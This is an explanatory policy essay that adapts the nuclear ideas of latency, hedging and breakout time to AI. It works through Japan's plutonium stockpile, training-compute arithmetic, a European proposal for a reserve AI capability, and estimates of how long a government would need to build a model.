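# AI latency: keeping the ability to build advanced AI quickly without building it

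## Nuclear latency, and what it takes to build an advanced AI model

AI latency is the capacity to build an advanced AI system within a known time, without having built it. To have this capacity, a government or company needs the chips, electricity, data, software and staff for the work. The term comes from nuclear strategy, as do most of the related vocabulary and many of the arguments for and against latency. Analysts in that field have spent decades studying countries that could make an atomic bomb but have not. The term reached AI policy in 2026 with a proposal for Europe.

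### Latency and hedging

Nuclear latency is the capacity to build a nuclear weapon, whether or not a country intends to. A country with reactors, an enrichment plant and good physicists has some of it even if its government has never considered building a bomb. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, treats latency as the normal condition of the nuclear age, arguing that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to, though some are closer than others. Calling a country latent is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies what it could build and how soon.

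Nuclear hedging is a policy of deliberately keeping the capacity to build a bomb while putting off the decision to build one. Ariel Levite, who soon afterwards became a senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, established the idea in the literature with *Never Say Never Again*, a 2002 article on why the 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states never came true. Part of the explanation was hedging, which earlier studies had neglected. Levite defined it as a national strategy between nuclear pursuit (trying to get a bomb) and nuclear rollback (giving up the effort). When a programme advances for ten years and then stalls, the government may have wanted the stall, rather than having failed or renounced the bomb. Levite also concluded that if many states are hedging, buying time is the central task of anyone trying to stop the spread of the bomb.

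Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, counts about thirty countries that have reached some degree of nuclear latency since the Second World War. Ten of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others hedged in some form. Eisenstadt summarizes hedging as latency plus intent, though his fuller definition also covers states that only appear to maintain the option to build weapons.

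Specialists use these terms inconsistently. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate unintentionally as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, so they would not call a hedging state merely latent. Eisenstadt applies the word to the capability whether or not there is intent. His usage is more convenient because an observer can establish the capability before debating the motive. Levite and Dalton also define a "threshold" state as one that could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. Under their definition, such a state needs not only hardware but also an intention to reach the threshold, a programme, a plan for converting the capability into weapons quickly, and some idea of how to use the status politically.

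### Why fissile material sets the pace

A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and a weapon typically requires around 90 per cent. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor. Extracting it, which is called reprocessing, means dissolving intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding. Both routes require large, costly and specialised plants, and Eisenstadt describes producing this material as traditionally the hardest step in building a bomb. Turning the material into a weapon takes additional time, but a state can do much of the design work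 beforehand, on a small scale and in secret.

The plants that enrich uranium for weapons also make fuel for power stations. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which about 7 are uranium-235. If we ignore the uranium-235 lost along the way, the plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach the 4 per cent that a typical power reactor uses, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. A country that enriches uranium for electricity has therefore already done most of the enrichment that a weapon requires.

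A breakout is an open dash from that position to a finished weapon, and a sneak-out is a secret one, made at plants the state has not declared to inspectors. Eisenstadt writes that Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried to sneak out and were caught before they succeeded. North Korea later broke out. No other member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, has done so.

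Breakout time is how long the dash to build a capability takes. Nuclear analysts usually measure it only until the state has enough weapons-grade material for one device, since producing that material is the slow part and the part inspectors can best estimate. Anyone who wants the finished capability cares about a longer interval, from the decision to build until something works. For AI, breakout time only makes sense as the longer interval, because no single ingredient of a model has quite the same role as uranium in a bomb.

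### Japan

Japan is the standard example of a country that has developed much of the ability to build nuclear weapons without building them. It has the means to enrich uranium, run power reactors, reprocess the spent fuel and make the recovered plutonium into new fuel, steps that together are called the fuel cycle. Eisenstadt describes it as the only country without nuclear weapons that can both enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium.

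At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, meaning plutonium already extracted from spent fuel, according to the latest official figures in the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in the United Kingdom and 12.8 in France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that one explosive device could be made. The stock inside Japan equals about 1,240 significant quantities, and the whole holding about 5,550.

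Those figures are multiples of a reference quantity, not counts of bombs. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium in Japan is fissile isotopes, well below the share weapon designers prefer, and most of the plutonium is in mixed-oxide powder or finished fuel assemblies, from which Japan would have to extract it chemically. Even if the figure of 1,240 were reduced substantially to account for these limits, it would probably still be too large for a nervous neighbour to ignore.

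Japan's declared policy is firmly against nuclear weapons. Under its three non-nuclear principles, it will not possess them, make them or allow them onto its territory, although Levite and Dalton note that the government is now reviewing these principles. The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. The government's principle is to hold no plutonium without a specific use, and in 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing its plutonium stockpile. IAEA inspectors have wide access, and in June 2026 the agency concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities.

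Eisenstadt says Japan has hedged since the 1950s, and cites a former Japanese official who spoke of a "tacit nuclear deterrent". Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that Japan has active plans for a weapons option. On their definitions, that would make Japan latent but not a hedger.

The energy industry offers a fairly good innocent explanation for the stockpile. Japan has little fuel of its own, so its utilities paid British and French plants to reprocess their spent fuel, expecting to burn the plutonium in reactors at home. The fast reactors that were supposed to use much of it never reached commercial service, and the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima accident led to the shutdown of the conventional ones. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) counts only 15 that have restarted since. On this account, the plutonium is fuel left without enough reactors to burn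 it. The changes in 2025 are consistent with this explanation. The domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of finished fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station, while Japan separated no new plutonium.

A sceptic can also cite these records. No Japanese reactor started burning fresh plutonium fuel in 2024 or 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against holding plutonium without a purpose. Civilian nuclear power also doesn't always leave a country with a large plutonium stockpile. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland built nuclear power without building weapons too, and each reported holding almost no plutonium at the end of 2024, according to a comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office.

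Japan's stockpile can't show which reading is right, because a careful hedger and an unlucky utility would leave much the same records. Past experience gives some reason to favour the innocent reading. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence analysts and academics have repeatedly inferred weapons intent where there was little or none, because they failed to take other motives seriously. Part of the disagreement is also about the word "hedger", which Eisenstadt applies even to a state that only appears to keep an option open. The two sides give similar estimates of Japan's capacity. Eisenstadt thinks Japan could probably produce weapons within a year if it faced a serious threat and lost American protection, while Levite and Dalton say within months. The capacity may also have effects regardless of motive. Ford hopes, only half in jest, that Japan's plutonium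 makes China's leaders more cautious.

### How developers make a model

The AI models widely used today are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for those weights. It requires compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used for the arithmetic), data for the model to learn from, and algorithms (the design of the function and the method for adjusting its weights). It also requires people who have trained models before, because much of the method is never published.

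The first stage is pre-training. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text, code and often images, and split it into short pieces called tokens. The model starts with random weights and repeatedly predicts the next token. A program measures the error, calculates how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

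The cost of this stage follows from a simple rule of thumb. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, and every weight used for every token, the total is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* counts single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Suppose a developer trains 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which was a large model by the standards of 2024 and is well below the biggest runs since. The bill is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for counting compute, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. With 16,000 of them the run lasts about 65 days, if nothing goes wrong.

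A newly pre-trained model can continue text but is poor at following instructions, and post-training teaches it to follow them. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its weights towards whatever scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. Post-training used to be a small final step. It now takes a large share of the effort at leading companies because models learn during it to work through long problems in mathematics and software, and developers use it to train them to refuse dangerous requests.

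Training produces a file of weights. Running the finished model, called inference, means loading that file onto chips and feeding it a user's text. This takes far less computing power than training. At two bytes per weight, the model above fills 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary storage drive, and two servers with eight H100s each can hold it in memory and run it. But serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on a research problem, can occupy as many chips as training did.

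The slow steps are mostly physical. Building a data centre and connecting it to enough electricity can take years, and a developer without chips has to wait for them. Once the hardware is in place, training takes weeks or months, and the developer needs more time beforehand for small experiments that test the recipe. This work mostly produces information, which is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, by theft or because the developer published them (an "open-weight" model), can run the model without repeating the training. Code and data sets are just as easy to copy, but chips and power stations are not, and an experienced team's skill transfers only if its members move.

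The comparison with a bomb programme starts to weaken here. One country's eight kilograms of plutonium are of no use to another, and a state that wants plutonium must make, buy or steal it. Model weights come from the most expensive computation in the process, but copying them costs almost nothing.

### Stopping short

A state can usefully stop short of a bomb because the ingredients alone, even ten tonnes of stored plutonium, cannot destroy a city. The boundary between ingredients and weapon is a little blurred. Eisenstadt mentions scholars who think the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let a member make weapon components without violating the treaty, whereas Levite and Dalton regard a state with finished cores and components as arguably past the threshold, hours or days from a bomb. But a store of reactor fuel clearly falls short of that threshold.

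AI development has no obvious gap of this sort. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, so if they halt a run halfway, they still have a working model, somewhat worse than the one they planned. An actor could build the data centre and hire the staff but not begin a large training run. It would then be abstaining from building advanced AI, but would need months of work to produce a model once it decided to. It could pre-train a model and hold off on post-training, which would shorten the wait considerably, but the weights would already be valuable, and a thief could do the post-training. Or it could complete a model some way behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day) and stop there, but that model would have counted as an advanced AI system not long before.

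Anyone hoping to hold an AI option the way Japan holds a nuclear one can do so only if they can find a stopping point where the remaining work is quick but the capability is still absent. To look for that point, they would first have to specify which capability they mean and how they would tell that a developer does not have it yet.

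## What counts as latent AI capability

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) brought the idea of latency into AI policy with *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" AI model quickly in a crisis, which is a much vaguer target than a nuclear bomb. They think Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers, and they cite an estimate that a fully European digital industry would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But if Europe only used other people's models, it would have nothing to fall back on when it lost access to them. They therefore propose keeping the engineers, chips and institutions needed to build a substitute, much as a country might keep factories that can switch to munitions in wartime.

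### The European proposal

Ward-Jackson and McBride would start with a coalition of willing countries rather than wait for all of Europe to agree. Each member would need some national capability in open-source AI before joining. France could offer Mistral, a company that trains its own models, although these lag behind American ones, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Germany might offer its Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining software, and the United Kingdom an enlarged version of its AI Security Institute, which tests models. These starting points are very unequal, since an agency that maintains software is a long way from being able to train a large model.

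The coalition would then run a permanent programme to adapt the best open-weight models, partly by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Ward-Jackson and McBride's example is SEA-LION, a Singaporean state programme that takes published models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and trains them further. The coalition would also pay for shared data sets and data centres in its own territory, and build a workforce that understands every stage of making a model. Member governments would buy open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers so that they could replace a model quickly. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, to avoid arguing about it after losing access.

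Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this trigger to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. One of their examples of a crisis is sudden export restrictions, and such restrictions came within five weeks of their article. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend non-Americans' access to its two most advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Foreign users got the more widely used model back on 1 July.

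A European coalition's trigger would have been met, but a new training run would have been little use in a 19-day outage, while switching suppliers would have helped. However, nobody in Europe could be sure on 12 June how long the order would last, and a coalition that waited to find out would have lost time it might need for training. The trigger would probably need two levels, one for changing suppliers and a higher one for starting to build.

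### Three conditions

Under a strict definition, an actor has latent AI capability if it lacks a named target capability, it controls the means to build that capability within a known time, and an observer can name the step it has not yet taken. If the only tests were "good enough" and "quickly", almost any rich country could claim to be latent.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that no country fully controls the inputs to frontier AI, not even the United States. Requiring self-sufficiency would therefore rule out every country. A more useful test of control is whether an outsider could stop the build once it had started. Chips already installed at home keep working if Nvidia refuses to sell any more, whereas rented access can end whenever the owner or the owner's government chooses. An essay from the Oxford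 Internet Institute suggests a way to check this that would reveal more than an inventory of equipment. A funder would impose a "virtual export restriction" on research teams, requiring them to show how their systems would function without a key foreign model, chip supply or source of compute.

The condition about the missing step excludes actors that already have the capability but choose not to use it, and actors that lack so much that nobody could say what they would do next. Japan already has separated plutonium, so its main remaining step would be turning some of it into a device. For an AI developer, the step might be starting or finishing a training run, or doing the post-training.

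A country could meet the three conditions by accident because, unlike Levite and Dalton's threshold test, they don't include intention. If it deliberately stayed in that position, it would be hedging.

### How the target changes the answer

Suppose a country has about 1,500 modern AI chips, a good engineering team and a large, clean data set, but has not yet trained a model. Whether it has latent AI capability depends on what it would try to build.

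South Korea gives a fair idea of what such a country could do. According to CNAS, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Pre-training took about 73 days of a four-month project. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. For a data set of about 10 trillion tokens, the formula for training compute gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the weights in use. That is about an eighteenth of the large 2024-scale run in the earlier example. The imaginary country is therefore latent for a sub-frontier model of this sort, because it would only need to start the run.

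As of June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects to train sub-frontier models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski even claim that a determined state can always build last year's model, because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Most national projects have been more modest. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all the models built from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. By comparison, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights.

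The same country is far from latent for a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs three to five billion dollars, as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. They also cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A country that had enough chips for a frontier model this year might therefore not have enough next year, and it would have to keep buying chips to remain latent, even if it never built a model.

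If the target is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, no actor meets the definition. Nobody has built such a system, so nobody knows how long it would take or can be sure which steps remain. The target also affects how useful latency would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which the first power to automate AI research could eventually neutralise its rivals with little sacrifice. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. A country that needed six months to catch up might then gain nothing from its latent capability. If he is wrong, a model some way behind the frontier might be enough for most purposes.

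Even "sub-frontier" is too vague unless the task is specified. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cites an average gap of about three months between the best open-weight and closed models on a general index of capability. But Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41, although the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. A government might therefore find Kimi K3 good enough for drafting and translation but not for cyber defence.

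Ward-Jackson and McBride never specify which capability they want. At different points they discuss deploying open-weight models, training a sub-frontier model from scratch, and building a "full-scale general-purpose model". These would require very different reserves.

### Sovereignty, adoption and other neighbouring policies

AI sovereignty has several meanings. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, assumes that a nation's sovereignty depends on its total computing power. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) treats sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices about AI, including by preserving some fallback capacity. McBride co-wrote that paper and Ward-Jackson contributed to it, so their version of latency looks like an attempt to specify what that fallback capacity would be.

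Sovereignty in this broader sense is mostly about who governs the AI a country uses, while latency is about what the country could build. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has considerable control over it, even if nobody in the country could train a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski call this inference sovereignty and distinguish it from training sovereignty. A country could also be latent without being very sovereign, if it had the team and chips to train a good model but all its hospitals depended on an American service.

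An adoption-first policy focuses on getting firms and public services to use AI, whoever makes it. Ward-Jackson and McBride associate this view with the economist Luis Garicano. They find it economically sensible but want to add a reserve to it. Widespread use creates customers for AI and teaches people how to fit it into a business, but it doesn't by itself create a team that can train a model.

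A fast follower builds its own version soon after a leader has shown that something works. It might always be a few months behind, but it builds the system every time, whereas a latent actor holds back. The follower already has a system close to the frontier, and may be latent with respect to the newest model. It also relies on leaders to show what works, and would have to find this out for itself if they stopped or hid what they were doing.

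Spreading purchases among suppliers is the practice most often confused with latent capability, because the London policy institute Chatham House calls it hedging. Its example is Japan, which buys American chips and cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank and invests in Japanese-language models. This kind of hedging preserves the option to change supplier, whereas Japan's nuclear option is an option to build. Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan for governments to practise switching suppliers also involves no latent capability to build anything, though it would have been the most useful part of their proposal in June 2026.

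### Five cases

A country with large data centres but no AI laboratory does not have latent capability for any model it would have to train. It lacks a team, and nobody can say with confidence how long it would take to build one from nothing. It may not control the data centres either. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them, or 48 per cent by investment value. These figures are rough, because the data end in 2024 and projects worth 36 per cent of the total had no identifiable operator. The US government can claim legal authority over American companies wherever they operate. The chips may also be unsuitable for training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a "Compute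 South" of countries whose infrastructure is mainly fit for running models that others have developed.

A country that rents compute abroad fails the test of control if the owner might cut it off, even if it has an excellent team and a clear target. Whether it fails depends on whose objections it has to worry about. A French laboratory that rents servers in Norway needs the consent of the operator and the Norwegian government, and if the operator is American, the US government may also have a say. The laboratory has latent capability only as long as all of them agree. This could be adequate for responding to a Chinese breakthrough but useless for responding to American export controls.

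A firm with a finished but unreleased model is not latent, because it already has the capability. It can use the model internally, and whether to release it is a commercial decision. A country with an undisclosed bomb is likewise already past latency. If the target were a service for 100 million people, the firm might still lack the chips to run it, so it could be latent for the service even though it has the model.

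The clearest case of latency is a firm that has stopped a training run and stored the weights. The firm already has the half-trained model's capabilities. Those of the planned model are latent, because the firm would have to resume the run to get them. To resume smoothly, it needs the weights, the data, the code and the record of recent adjustments that the training program uses to choose the size of the next one. It also needs chips, which it may have since given to another project. Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do at the end of a run, so it is somewhat uncertain which capabilities are latent.

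A state running adapted foreign open-weight models has the capability of those models, and nobody abroad can delete its copies. Many governments are in this position. CNAS finds that 14 of 25 national model projects that disclose their starting model used Llama. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that weights alone are not enough. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips, and a state without them would have the weights but could not run the model as a service. Adapting models also teaches engineers part of the work of training one, so such a state may be partway to latency for a model of its own. But if foreign developers stopped publishing weights, it would be left with the models it had already downloaded, and it would be latent for better ones only if it could do the rest of the training itself.

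### Running lesser models in peacetime

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that members of a European coalition adapt and run lesser AI models in ordinary times, so that their engineers stay in practice and contribute to the economy while they wait for a crisis. This is fairly close to keeping a few small bombs in service for practice, which Japan does not do. The comparison with Japan's civil nuclear industry therefore works reasonably well for the data centres and staff, but less well for the models. A power reactor is a different kind of object from a bomb, whereas a lesser model can already do some of what a government would want from a better one.

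The coalition would therefore already have a sub-frontier capability and be latent only for something more advanced. That makes it harder to identify the step it has yet to take. Engineers who improved a working model every few months might reach the "good enough" standard without any government deciding to build anything. This would be no great problem for Europe, since Ward-Jackson and McBride want it to stop short of a large model because of the cost, not as a policy of abstention like Japan's on nuclear weapons.

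*Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, published in Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, argues that a country needs a credible model of its own, already built and on its own soil, to survive being cut off. A government that took this advice would have a model rather than the latent ability to build one, and would still have to work out whether it could build a better one quickly.

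## What has to be kept, and how long it takes to turn into a model

A government that wants a new AI model in a hurry has to decide to build one, gather the chips and people, train the model, post-train it and put it into service. Its breakout time is the sum of these five stages:

*T* = decide + assemble + train + post-train + deploy

Training is the only stage whose length can be calculated with a simple formula. The length of the other stages depends on what the government has kept ready. Some ingredients cost far more to keep than others, and some go out of date much faster.

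### Chips and electricity

Chips are the most expensive thing to hold in reserve. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, so reserving 20,000 of them would cost about $350 million a year. They would also need roughly 30 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. A training run might need the chips for only two or three months, so leaving them idle the rest of the time would be wasteful. A government could instead let universities and firms use them, under contracts that allow it to take them back. This makes the reserve much cheaper but lengthens the assembly stage, because the users have to stop their own work and engineers have to get all the chips working on one job.

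The chips don't all have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together. Their concern was states cheating on a treaty, but the technique would work equally well for a coalition with a cluster in each of four countries. The sites would have to exchange data constantly over slower connections, so each chip would probably get less done.

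An H100 that still works performs as many operations in its third year as in its first. But the compute used to train leading models keeps growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a figure of about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, the share of a leading training run that a fixed stock of chips can perform halves about every six months.

How easily a country could get chips in a crisis depends on the kind of crisis. In normal conditions, a country with money could outbid some of the existing users in a large rental market. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity even to Anthropic and Google, and another Epoch AI analysis finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. However, American export controls would put much of this capacity out of reach, and another seller would be hard to find because, as *The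 Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out, a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, worries that states expecting a ban will stockpile chips first. A state that fears losing its supplier has the same reason to buy early.

### Data, weights and code

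These ingredients cost almost nothing to store. Even the text for a 15-trillion-token run would take up only perhaps 60 terabytes.

Preparing the data is the expensive part. Developers used to train on fairly raw web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and build practice tasks that a program can score. An Epoch AI newsletter on the causes of AI progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. The newsletter argues that better data may explain much of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. If that is right, a data set that nobody has worked on for two years is missing a large part of what makes newer models better, even though the stored text is intact. The data set may also be too small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training data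 per active weight in these models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

A country could collect more web text within weeks of a crisis. Practice tasks take longer to get because specialists have to write and check them. Answers from leading foreign models are also valuable, but a country relying on them has to collect them in advance because it might lose access just when it needs them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own.

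A stored model stays as capable as it was while newer models improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the frontier advances each year by about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Training code needs more attention than weights because engineers have to adapt it to new chips and new versions of the software it depends on. Code that nobody has run for two years may well fail.

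### People who have done it before

Paying a hundred engineers half a million dollars each would cost $50 million a year, a seventh of the rent on the 20,000 chips. It would be harder to keep them good at building advanced AI when the country has decided not to build it.

The best-known argument that such skills fade comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, meaning judgement that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. For example, designers learned from older colleagues and test explosions how far to trust a computer simulation that left things out. If design and testing stopped long enough for the experienced designers to retire, a country that wanted the bomb again would have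 to reinvent part of it.

Some of their evidence came from the countries that built the bomb after the United States. Soviet physicists had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and several British physicists had worked there, yet both countries still needed years. Both also had to produce the fissile material, which makes the delay weaker evidence. A more direct case came in the 2000s, when the United States needed to make more of a classified warhead material code-named Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. The agency had to work out how to make the material again.

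AI developers have better records than that. A training program specifies every step, and a new team with the same code, data and chips could run it again. But the program usually doesn't record which alternatives failed, or how an engineer realised that a sudden rise in the error came from a faulty chip rather than bad data. Nobody knows how fast this kind of skill fades, because no leading developer has stopped training for several years and then started again.

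AI engineers can also practise more easily than bomb designers. A rehearsal a hundredth the size of a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would occupy 20,000 H100s for about 17 hours and cost roughly $700,000. It would test the code and give most of the team practice, although some faults only appear after weeks on thousands of chips. A full-scale rehearsal would reveal those too, but it would also produce the model the country was supposed to be holding off from building.

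The greater danger is probably that the team's knowledge goes out of date, even if the team forgets nothing. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after the start of October 2024 was a reasoning model. A team that had stopped work in summer 2024 and returned a year later would have been expert in the previous method. So a latent actor needs its engineers to keep training real models, even if they are small, and to keep up with other developers' methods.

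Planning to hire such people during a crisis would be risky. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and most of them presumably have good jobs already. A country building something well behind the frontier could choose from more people, but it would still be asking them to move quickly, perhaps from a country it was in dispute with.

### A body able to decide

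The cheapest thing to keep is a group of officials with the authority to start building. They need a budget they can spend at once, the legal right to take chips back from other users, and someone technically competent to choose the design. A government can't put all this in place in an emergency, particularly if it has to pass a law or get several countries to agree. The arrangements also become outdated as governments change and officials move to other jobs, so somebody needs to go through them again every year or so.

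### The length of a training run

The training stage lasts

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and *u* is the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. As an illustration, 20,000 H100s with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40 per cent use perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about 72 days and cost around $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two years. OpenAI avoided such a long wait for GPT-4.5 by using far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that it trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days.

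The 40 per cent figure may be too high for a team that is out of practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent when they estimate the pre-training costs of Chinese developers, whose H800 chips have slower memory and connections than the H100. At 20 per cent, the 72-day run would last 145 days.

Post-training uses chips even less efficiently, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If post-training needed a tenth as many operations as pre-training and ran at 10 per cent utilisation, it would add 29 days, two-fifths the length of the pre-training run.

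A developer also has to find out what to train. Epoch AI estimates, partly from projections OpenAI had shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu put the share spent on final training runs at 9.6 per cent. The rest went on experiments, generating data, and models that OpenAI never released. They put the share for final runs at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax.

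These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP would be somewhat different, because experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs. Spending is the more useful measure for breakout time, because developers pay for chips by the hour whether or not the chips are busy. If the illustrative 72-day run took up the same share of chip time as OpenAI's final runs, the country would need about 680 more days on its 20,000 chips for everything else. With MiniMax's share, it would need about 250 more days.

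A latent actor could do most of those experiments before deciding to build. This may be the best use of its chips in peacetime, although the results will become outdated as methods change. It might also skip some experiments by copying what works elsewhere. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend more of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

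Suppose a well-prepared country takes 30 days to decide, 30 to assemble its chips and staff, and 14 to test the model and put it into service. These numbers are only illustrative, but with the training times above they give

30 + 30 + 72 + 29 + 14 = 175 days

Training takes less than half of the total time. Doubling the country's chips would save about 50 days if they worked together equally well, but the reserve would cost another $350 million a year. Agreeing on the decision procedure in advance, so that work could start after five days, would save 25 days for almost nothing. SK Telecom's A.X K1 project provides a rough check on these proportions: about seven weeks of its four months went on work other than pre-training.

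### Better algorithms shorten the wait

Each year, a developer needs less compute to match an old model. Researchers agree on this but not on how fast the requirement is falling, and the differences between their estimates matter a great deal to anyone holding a fixed stock of chips.

The lowest of the main estimates, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that it covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski use the same rate, expressed as a halving every eight months.

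Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, arrived at about sixfold in 2025. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to give 179 models a score on one scale. They then assumed that

*S* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *S* is a model's score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much the score rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same score with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. They estimated Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

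The estimate depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues took from just three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations imply savings of four- to fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and give a range of 1 to 50.

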